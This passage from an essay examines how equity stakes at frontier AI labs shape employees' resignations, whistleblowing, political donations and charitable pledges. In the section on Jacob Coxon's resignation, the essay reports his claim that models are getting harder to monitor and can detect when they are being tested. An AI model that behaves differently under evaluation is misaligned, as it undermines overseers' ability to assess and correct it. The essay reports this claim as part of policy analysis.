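California narrowed the gap with SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. It protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law, but only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law covers. The final text protects reports of catastrophic danger only from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.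 An engineer who discovers a hazard outside her own work may have no protection. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist instead of to the authorities or to people with power inside the company.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it also covers dangers that are not illegal. In September 2026, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to send confidential reports, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

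Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the civil servants' "substantial and specific" standard to AI workers nationwide. It would also stop companies from using confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers or forcing their complaints into arbitration, as OpenAI's release did. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed it as still in a Senate committee, where only one of the 23 members had co-sponsored it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in mid-October.

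The bill has support from people who know the labs well. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) judges that it already does well against best practice. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports employees of frontier labs, and its founder, Karl Koch, is one of the three writers of the Sayidali article. They identify three weaknesses:

- Companies could still write unenforceable gagging clauses, which would go on deterring people who don't know their rights.
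- Unpaid outside testers would have no protection.
- The bill doesn't expressly treat the loss of vested equity as retaliation. A court might do so, or might decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value.

The last gap would leave the courts to decide the main issue in the 2024 dispute. Sayidali and colleagues think one added sentence would close it. Exclusion from a tender offer would need a similar fix, since a company can use exclusion to pressure someone without taking away their equity.

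Even a stronger version of the bill would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public, because the bill protects people who report concerns to their managers, a regulator or Congress.

### The labs' current terms

None of the main labs seems to publish its standard departure agreement, so outsiders must rely on what the companies have announced. OpenAI's promises of May 2024 appear to remain in effect. The company has since replaced the old units with ordinary stock but has not disclosed whether it kept similar powers over that stock. It still decides who may sell in its tender offers. Anthropic's staff will be free of that kind of control when their lock-up ends.

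Anthropic went further in October 2024 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. It committed not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and to let anyone who had signed such a clause disclose it. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the policy's 2026 version as similar to the earlier ones.

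The labs have been slower to publish their rules for reporting concerns internally. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) found that OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024 and Anthropic had published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French lab Mistral had published nothing or only fragments.

These internal channels matter because most people complain to their employer first. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, as did 95 per cent of those who suffered retaliation. The second figure shows why an employee needs to trust the person who receives her report. It doesn't show that internal channels cause retaliation, since a company can hardly punish someone for a complaint it hasn't heard about.

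Under the policy Anthropic published in December 2025, reports that the company has broken its own safety rules go to Jared Kaplan, and complaints about Kaplan go to the president, Daniela Amodei. Staff can report anonymously. But Kaplan and Amodei are both co-founders, so the people who judge whether a safety complaint is serious have more money at stake in the decision than almost anyone else at the company.

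## What individual resignations, warnings and silences show

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's departure agreement proved that at least one person would risk most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise the company. Individual cases can also reveal motives, especially when a court makes someone's private notes public. But they can't show how common a motive is, because a researcher who worries about a model but stays silent to protect her shares leaves no record.

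Publicity also determines which cases outsiders hear about. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three resignation posts with much the same message. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026, passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres in between, and warns that the size of an audience does not show whether a warning is true.

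### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in 2026 and resigned on 8 September. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff there had to stay for six before any stock vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

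Coxon's first stock would therefore have vested in early November, about two weeks before the company listed. On a four-year schedule, that would have been an eighth of his grant. He couldn't have known the exact listing date, but reporters already expected the company to list that autumn at a value of up to $2 trillion. Employees in Gong, Zhang and Zhou's study typically put off quitting for longer than the two months he had left to wait.

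He still had equity in OpenAI, though. If he spent about two years and eight months there, two-thirds of a standard four-year grant would have vested. Nobody has published the value of his equity, but given OpenAI's average stock pay, it could easily be worth millions. That may have made it easier for him to give up his stock at the other lab.

His posts accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no one else to behave responsibly. He told Mills that he quit because of the combination of the pressure to win and models that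 were getting harder to monitor and could now detect when someone was testing them.

He did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He was describing reasoning motivated by rivalry, and he did not blame his colleagues' shares in any of these statements.

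Critics attacked his credentials, his publicity and his argument. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that the Daily Caller reported he joined Anthropic only in July, and that some critics said he worked there for six weeks. Either would make his account of how Anthropic works less reliable, though he would have given up all his stock there in any case. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the posts within the next 15 minutes. Paddo replies that anyone who leaves with a message arranges some publicity.

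Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon is sincere but considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He argues that lab staff's environment distorts their forecasts, especially at Anthropic. If so, the people around an employee could bias her towards alarm while her shares bias her towards optimism. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon hadn't told people what to do, which is not quite fair because one of Coxon's posts suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

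Another suspicion, which the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes to sceptics, is that warnings of doom are a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon answered that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His OpenAI equity weakens that answer a little, because fear might raise OpenAI's value too, but the ban he suggested would almost certainly lower it.

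He may have gained in other ways. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he now has more career choices, and he has talked about writing independent commentary or working for an auditor. But fame would have seemed unlikely beforehand, given how few people had read Sharma's post seven months earlier. On the day Anthropic went public, he was speaking to protesters outside its headquarters.

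### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there, writing "Jacob is correct here" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

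Hubinger joined in early 2023, when the company had about 100 people, so his stake is probably far above the median. He wrote about the danger ten weeks before the listing, when American companies usually ask staff to say as little as possible. This suggests that a large holding in one company is not enough to keep people quiet about danger.

However, his reply may have put his job at less risk than it seems, because he was repeating what his chief executive believes. Anthropic warns of catastrophe in its own prospectus, and five days after the resignation Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hubinger went further with his remark about having no plan, because he was judging the company's own work, including the part he leads.

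Paddo points out that Anthropic's leaders agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon suggested a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote in an essay the same week that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A short delay shared by every lab costs an employee with equity little, but a permanent halt would cost her the whole stake. The leaders stopped agreeing with Coxon at about the point where the remedy becomes expensive for shareholders. A self-interested shareholder would draw the line there, but so would someone who sincerely expects a less careful rival to take over if Anthropic stops.

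Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers keep developing AI because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. He was describing companies' incentives, which put pressure on staff whether or not they own shares.

Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This is one person's impression, but if senior employees also own more equity, it counts against the theory that equity makes people complacent. However, wealth at Anthropic depends more on joining early than on rank, and the earliest recruits came largely from the AI safety community. They may have been worried long before they were rich, and might be even more worried without the shares.

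Two open letters suggest that an employer's attitude strongly affects employees' willingness to speak openly. Six of the 13 people behind the "right to warn" letter of June 2024 stayed anonymous, by The Hill's count. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

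Staff had far more equity in 2026 than in 2024, so if wealth alone kept people quiet, fewer should have signed the 2026 letter than the 2024 one. But the 2026 signers asked for tools to slow every lab at once, which shareholders have less reason to fear than the 2024 signers' request that companies give up their power over critics.

### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the evening of 20 November more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within two days.

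The signatories had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. With Altman gone, the sale was in doubt, and a mass departure would have left the units worth very little. After he returned, the sale went ahead.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, explained on a podcast in May 2024 why staff had supported his return. She said they had come to believe the company would collapse without him. Some wanted the money from the tender offer, but others loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about the work. She also said people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate. Toner had lost her board seat in the affair, so she had her own reasons to doubt that staff supported him freely.

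In December 2023, Business Insider published an employee's account that the letter came from a group of long-serving staff, who had the most influence and equity, and that they had phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. According to the same account, nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. The account suggests that people with large stakes organised the campaign and people with smaller ones went along with it.

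The tender offer can't explain everyone's signature. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least 395 of its 770 employees had joined since then. Under OpenAI's one-year cliff at the time, none of these recent hires had vested units to sell. Even if all of the roughly 70 people who didn't sign were recent hires, more than four-fifths of the recent hires signed. They still had reason to protect the value of their unvested units, and many had presumably turned down other jobs to get those units.

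Peer pressure to sign a petition grows as more people sign it. The first few people to sign were defying their board. By the time 600 colleagues had signed, adding a name carried almost no risk, while refusing might have looked like siding with the directors who seemed to be wrecking the company. Threatening to leave also carried little risk, because Microsoft's chief technology officer had publicly promised to match everyone's pay, and nobody would have to leave if the board gave in.

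Ilya Sutskever's signature is the hardest to explain by money. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and, as a director, had voted to dismiss Altman. Three days later he signed a letter demanding the resignation of the board he sat on, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part and had never intended to harm the company. As a co-founder he presumably had a large stake, but he already held it when he voted. By the time he signed, however, the company he had helped to build looked likely to collapse.

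Signing the letter did not necessarily mean choosing speed over safety. The board told staff almost nothing about why it had removed Altman, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, wrote that the reason was not any specific disagreement about safety. Someone who cared only about safety might also have signed, to keep OpenAI's researchers from moving to Microsoft.

The episode does show how much power employees have when they act together. The independent directors held no equity, which was supposed to let them put the mission before profit, and the staff defeated them in five days. This is a precedent for Roberto Tallarita's worry that Anthropic's founders and employees could unite against its disinterested trustees.

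### Leavers in other financial positions

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 at 75, as it was merging its AI research groups into Google DeepMind. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 20 per cent. Google had bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, and any Google shares he had would have been easy to sell, so if wealth lets people speak freely, he should have been among those most able to do so.

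Yet he resigned before he spoke out, explaining that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how his words would affect Google. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Money may have made it easier for him to leave, but loyalty or good manners towards his employer still kept him from speaking while he worked there.

Mills similarly contrasts Coxon with other researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested and leaving cost them less.

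Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and his letter was much less direct than Coxon's. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That could refer to money, competition or something ordinary about working life, so readers can interpret it to fit their own theories.

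The case of Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to a before-and-after test. He left in early 2023 and signed the non-disparagement agreement. In May 2024, after OpenAI had released him from it, he wrote that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. In April 2025, he and 11 other former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI's non-profit parent had to keep control of the business.

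Anyone in that group who still held OpenAI units was arguing against their own financial interests. The restructuring was to remove the cap on profits, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment by $10 billion if the restructuring failed. So Hilton kept quiet while OpenAI could take his equity away, and criticised the company once he risked losing only part of that equity's value. Not everyone in the group had such a clear conflict. Todor Markov, for example, had moved to Anthropic and presumably owned stock there.

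Resignations are hardest to interpret when people leave to join or found a rival. When Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", the company still claimed the power to cancel its critics' equity, so the criticism took some courage. But he joined Anthropic the same month, and any stock it gave him in 2024 has since multiplied in value.

Anthropic's seven founders are the extreme example of people who objected to a lab on safety grounds without giving up AI wealth. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with the technology. Some former employees also said that Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally. In 2021 the founders could hardly have expected their present fortunes, so the money is poor evidence of their motives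 at the time. Their departure also added another competitor to the AI race.

### Greg Brockman's private notes

Most evidence about motives comes from what people choose to tell journalists. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced better evidence, the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, who has since become a large political donor. In September 2017, OpenAI was still purely a non-profit and Brockman had no shares in it. OpenAI says Musk was then demanding majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit company.

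Fortune (2026) quotes the entries by Brockman that the judge cited when she sent the case to trial. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, Brockman wrote that they could not claim to be committed to the non-profit if they did something else three months later.

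Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Associated Press, 2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The $29 billion in that headline is roughly the amount by which his stake exceeds the target in his notes. Brockman said he had earned the stake with "blood, sweat, and tears", according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

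OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the notes selectively, and published a longer version of the November entry. Musk's filing had quoted the line "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. The longer version records what several founders said while discussing how to part from Musk. This context makes the entry look less like a secret plan, but it doesn't soften the question about $1 billion, which was Brockman's own, as much.

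The notes prove that a founder of a frontier lab was thinking about a personal fortune while he helped decide the lab's legal form, but not that the money determined the choice. He also worried about control in the same passage, and many people who wanted the mission to succeed thought that a non-profit could never raise enough money. There is nothing in the notes about testing, release dates or danger. Any effect on speed would be indirect, through turning OpenAI into a company that had to satisfy investors.

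Altman offers a useful comparison. He has said publicly that he holds no ownership stake in OpenAI, as Quartz (2026) notes. One of the company's two leaders therefore has nearly $30 billion riding on its value and the other reportedly has nothing, yet they have pursued the same strategy for a decade. Power, fame and belief in the project can evidently motivate someone as strongly as equity does. (Altman has also invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, so he isn't free of financial interest.)

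### The cases compared

| Case | Equity | Employed when speaking? | What was at risk | What was said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon, 2026 | None vested at Anthropic; some in OpenAI | No | His whole Anthropic grant | Both labs are acting irresponsibly |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Undisclosed, probably large | Yes | His job and unvested stock, in theory | Over 10 per cent risk, and no plan yet |
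| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Mixed; about half had nothing vested | Yes | The tender offer and the company's survival | Bring Altman back |
| Hinton, 2023 | Probably saleable | No | Little | AI is dangerous; Google behaved well |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Vested, but OpenAI could cancel it | No | Most of his family's wealth | Refused to promise silence |
| Hilton, until May 2024 | Vested, but OpenAI could cancel it | No | All his vested equity | Nothing |
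| Hilton, 2025 | Vested and safe | No | Part of its value | Opposed the restructuring |
| Anthropic's founders, 2021 | Any OpenAI units they had | No | Unvested units | Little at first; founded a rival |
| Brockman, 2017 | None yet | Yes | A possible future fortune | Nothing in public; private notes on reaching $1 billion |

If equity keeps people quiet, most critics should be people with little left to lose, and silent people should start talking when the threat to their equity ends. Hilton began speaking once that threat ended, and he said equity had kept him quiet. Hinton had little to lose, and Coxon had no vested stock in the company he was leaving. Kokotajlo is the clear exception, and Hubinger may be another. The other cases fit the pattern, which is strongest where the employer could take vested equity away.

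If wealth frees people to criticize, critics should come mainly from those who have sold their shares or easily could, and more should appear after each tender offer. Hinton and the others who left Google fit this pattern. Coxon does too if his OpenAI stake gave him some security. But OpenAI's staff have sold more than $9 billion of stock, and no prominent critic seems to have said that a tender offer freed them to speak. Most of the richest people in the industry, including Anthropic's founders and Brockman, are still building AI.

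A third possibility is that people follow their employer and colleagues, regardless of what they own. If so, they should speak out in large numbers when the company approves and seldom when it doesn't. The November 2023 letter fits this only partly, because staff defied the board, although nearly all their managers did too. The contrast between the 2024 and 2026 letters fits better, and so does the support for Coxon from colleagues whose chief executive agreed with him.

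No employee with a large unsold stake appears to have argued publicly, under her own name and while still employed, that her lab should not release a particular model. General warnings about extinction have become almost routine, but opposing a launch would risk her job, her unvested stock and the share price at once. Equity could explain why no one has done this, but so could confidentiality agreements, because the evidence that a particular model is unsafe nearly always belongs to the lab.

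## How equity holders spend, lobby and give

A lab employee could lose her job for opposing a launch, but if she donates to a politician who wants to regulate the lab, she loses only the money she gives. The donation usually leaves a public record. US law requires federal campaigns to report the name and employer of everyone who gives them more than $200, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the names.

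Published totals often combine money from companies, founders and investors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That sum includes both gifts from AI companies and personal gifts from their leaders and backers, so it is not evidence of what an engineer with shares wants.

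Most of the large gifts go to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Some non-profit groups also campaign, without having to name their donors.

### Leading the Future and Greg Brockman

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is the main super PAC network opposing strict AI rules. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network's chief aim as a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws. The network copied its method from a cryptocurrency super PAC, which built a huge fund to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones.

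Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $50 million between them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in September 2025. The lead committee received $50.3 million in 2025, nearly all of it from these four people, according to its year-end report to the FEC (2026). By early December 2026 the network's committees had reported receiving $80.8 million, 31 per cent of it from the Brockmans.

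The network itself claimed to have raised much more, over $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to its affiliated non-profit, and some may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid.

After the election, Citation Needed put the network's spending for and against candidates at $37.6 million across 50 races. All $8.2 million of its negative spending targeted Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The network's largest expenditure in the general election was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*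 (Stan, 2026) reports that she lost, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed.

Self-interest could easily explain a gift as large as Brockman's. His stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, so a law that cut the company's value by 20 per cent would cost him about $6 billion. Spending $25 million to prevent it would be financially worthwhile if it lowered the law's chance of passing by just 0.42 percentage points. He may also sincerely think that a patchwork of state laws would do harm, and we can't infer his motive from the donation alone.

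Brockman had planned to give the Leading the Future network another $25 million, but *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that he withdrew it in the autumn of 2026 after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Many of those staff owned shares that lighter regulation might have made more valuable. They may have disliked the network's aims, or they may have worried about OpenAI's reputation, which also affects the share price. Either way, owning equity didn't make them support their president's campaign against regulation.

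### Anthropic and its founders

Anthropic's corporate money, by contrast, went to a non-profit whose Public First super PACs support candidates who favour AI safety rules. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page in the news site's campaign-finance tracker, lists two gifts totalling $40 million to the non-profit, Public First Action. The group doesn't disclose its donors, but it said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anthropic's first gift, of $20 million, was a quarter of that.

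Sledge (2026) points out in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction may have had little practical effect, because if Anthropic pays for public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. The group gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC.

By 22 October the super PACs in the network had spent $23.3 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. They spent $13.2 million of that supporting Bores, so more AI money went to supporting him than to opposing him.

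Anthropic's founders have given little to politics in their own names. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million in May, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. That is about 0.005 per cent of his $19.9 billion stake at the listing price. By comparison, the Brockmans' $25 million is about 0.08 per cent of Greg Brockman's stake. The tracker lists gifts of $5,000 or less from three other Anthropic founders.

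### What ordinary employees gave

By mid-October 2026, Anthropic's other employees had given about $4.3 million to the political groups and candidates in Transformer's tracker. None of it went to Leading the Future. Most went to Public First and to a committee supporting Bores, and the candidates who received the most directly were these three:

- Alex Bores: $263,000
- Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's main AI safety bills: $202,199
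- Manny Rutinel, a state legislator in Colorado: $191,863

A further $360,000 went to AnthroPAC, a committee that Anthropic set up in April. Employees can voluntarily give it up to $5,000 a year each, and it supports candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees' donations to the committee are weaker evidence of their own views on regulation, because the committee chooses the candidates.

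Five people gave $3.1 million of the $4.3 million. One engineer gave Public First $999,900, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest in 2024, gave $600,000 to three committees in its network. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning, gave the legal maximum of $7,000 to each of four candidates.

Few of their colleagues donated. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000 in total and averaging more than $12,500 per donor. That implies at most about 70 donors at a company that employed 5,300 people by November. More employees gave later, but the recorded donors are still a committed minority.

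Some OpenAI employees also gave to the side opposing their president's. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, two employees together gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supported Bores, and another gave $200,000 to a second pro-Bores committee. Sixteen gave a total of $86,000 directly to Bores, and 17 gave a total of $93,000 to Wiener. These gifts add up to $584,000, and the Brockmans gave more than 40 times that amount.

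One Google DeepMind employee gave Public First $250,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Employees listed under Google gave another $274,451 to candidates and groups, 71 per cent of it to Wiener, Bores and Rutinel.

| Whose money | Amount | Main recipient | Recipient's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, investors | $50 million | Leading the Future | Against strict rules |
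| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future | Against strict rules |
| Anthropic, the company | $40 million | Public First Action | For safety rules |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First | For safety rules |
| Anthropic's other employees | $4.3 million | Public First | For safety rules |
| OpenAI's employees | at least $0.6 million | Groups and candidates supporting AI rules | For safety rules |

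The tracker can miss donations. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says it follows selected committees and matches donors to companies by declared employer. An engineer who gave to an ordinary candidate because he opposed regulation might not appear. Gifts to non-profits are also hidden on both sides.

An employee's financial interest is too small to explain these donations in either direction. Suppose that political money changes the chance of a law passing by 0.42 percentage points per $25 million, the rate at which Brockman's gift would have just been worthwhile. A $7,000 donation would then change that chance by about one in a million. If the law would cost her $2 million, as in the earlier example of a 20 per cent fall in a $10 million stake, her expected gain from donating $7,000 to defeat it would be about $2. Conviction, friendship or the wish to be part of a cause must explain the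 rest, although owning the stock might still have influenced what she believes.

The donors have mostly backed rules that would apply to every lab, which may cost shareholders little. A better test is whether they fund measures that would clearly reduce the value of their shares. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement, which Mowshowitz considers the core of Anthropic's business plan. By the middle of that month, Anthropic employees had given $28,600 to El-Sayed and $63,000 to Mallory McMorrow, one of his rivals in the primary. Many of the gifts to El-Sayed probably came before he called for the ban, so the $28,600 likely overstates their support for it.

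### The letter supporting SB 1047

In September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a public letter urging California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans and follow them. The state could have sued a developer whose violation caused a catastrophe.

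OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. Anthropic's signatories were not, because the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs after the legislature adopted some of the changes it wanted. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, also supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it at the end of the month.

The letter is good evidence that some people at the labs wanted binding rules that their employers lobbied against. It is weaker evidence about equity, because the former employees who signed had no job or unvested stock to lose, and some of the current employees who signed had much smaller stakes than Anthropic's staff have now. OpenAI had also withdrawn its threat to vested equity less than four months earlier. The 113 signatories were a small fraction of the labs' technical staff, and nobody knows how many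 of the others opposed the bill, feared for their careers or didn't follow California politics.

### SB 53 and Anthropic's leaked draft bill

A year later Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, became law with Anthropic's support. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. Anthropic was already publishing much of this, so the law imposed less on it than on a rival that disclosed less.

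A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, and overriding state law is also Leading the Future's main goal. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the draft appeared to stop states from blocking dangerous systems while making it very hard for the federal government to block them. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

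In his reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but said its overall record included many choices that had cost it money. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. His other examples included strict biological safeguards and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

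SB 53 and the leaked draft are weak evidence of what Anthropic's employees want. A few executives and policy staff decide a company's position without a vote from most engineers, and they have to consider rivals, customers and what Congress might pass. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future, but the OpenAI employees in the donation records mostly supported its opponents.

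### The founders' pledge and employees' gifts

Anthropic's seven founders have promised far more to charity than anyone has spent on AI politics. Their pledge of 80 per cent of their equity could total over $100 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The pledge was worth $111 billion at the listing price and about $161 billion two weeks later, when the share price was $119.68.

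The founders could not take part in the first-day sale, so most of the $111 billion cannot yet be cash. Neither they nor the company seem to have published how much of the pledged money they have paid out.

Ordinary employees have made smaller commitments, some of which Anthropic matches. Kanchwala reports that Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animal welfare, has received gifts of about $100,000 and $50,000 from Anthropic employees and is discussing others worth millions.

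Many American donors give shares through a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity. The donor gives up the shares permanently and can claim a tax deduction at once, but may wait years to recommend which causes should get the money, because American law sets no deadline. For tax purposes, an employee can therefore have given away $5 million before any working charity has received any of it. The funds generally don't publish figures for individual accounts, and there seems to be no public total for lab employees' giving through them.

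Anthropic itself says it will give local causes $50 million before 2028, and it plans a public benefit fund that will start with 5 per cent of the company's shares. At the listing price, 5 per cent of the 13.2 billion shares now in issue would be worth about $55 billion. If the company issues new stock for the fund, it will dilute every shareholder's stake, and an employee with $10 million of shares would lose about $500,000.

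### What a planned gift does to the donor's motives

The employee from the earlier examples has $10 million of equity and $1 million of other savings. If she firmly plans to give away 80 per cent of the equity, the rule that cuts her lab's value by 20 per cent would cost her personally $400,000 instead of $2 million.

Her loss of well-being falls by much less. She now expects to live on $3 million, and under logarithmic utility a drop to $2.6 million lowers her well-being by ln(3) − ln(2.6) = 0.14 units, compared with 0.20 if she had planned to keep everything. A pledge of 80 per cent therefore removes only about 30 per cent of her selfish reason to oppose the rule.

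The rule would also cost her charities $1.6 million. That money could save about 320 lives at roughly $5,000 per life, a common estimate for the most effective health charities. This gives her an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and she may feel that opposing the rule is generous.

But an altruist also has to count everyone whom the rule might protect. Suppose she considers the founders' whole pledge as well as her own gift. A 20 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would reduce the pledge by $22 billion, enough to save about 4.5 million lives at $5,000 each, or about 0.05 per cent of the world's population. If the rule lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points, it would save more lives than the lost donations would have. A selfish holder of the same stake needed the rule to lower that chance by 4.4 points.

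A donor who reasons consistently should accept much more regulation than a selfish shareholder would. But she may think about the children her money could save and forget the far larger number of people that a small reduction in risk could protect. Weighing her donations against regulation is also harder if she plans to fund AI safety research, because she may believe that her money would lower the same risk.

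Once she has transferred the shares and the charity has sold them, a later fall in the price can't reduce the gift. Giving early therefore removes her altruistic reason for wanting the share price to stay high, as well as part of her selfish one.

### Safety groups funded by lab shareholders

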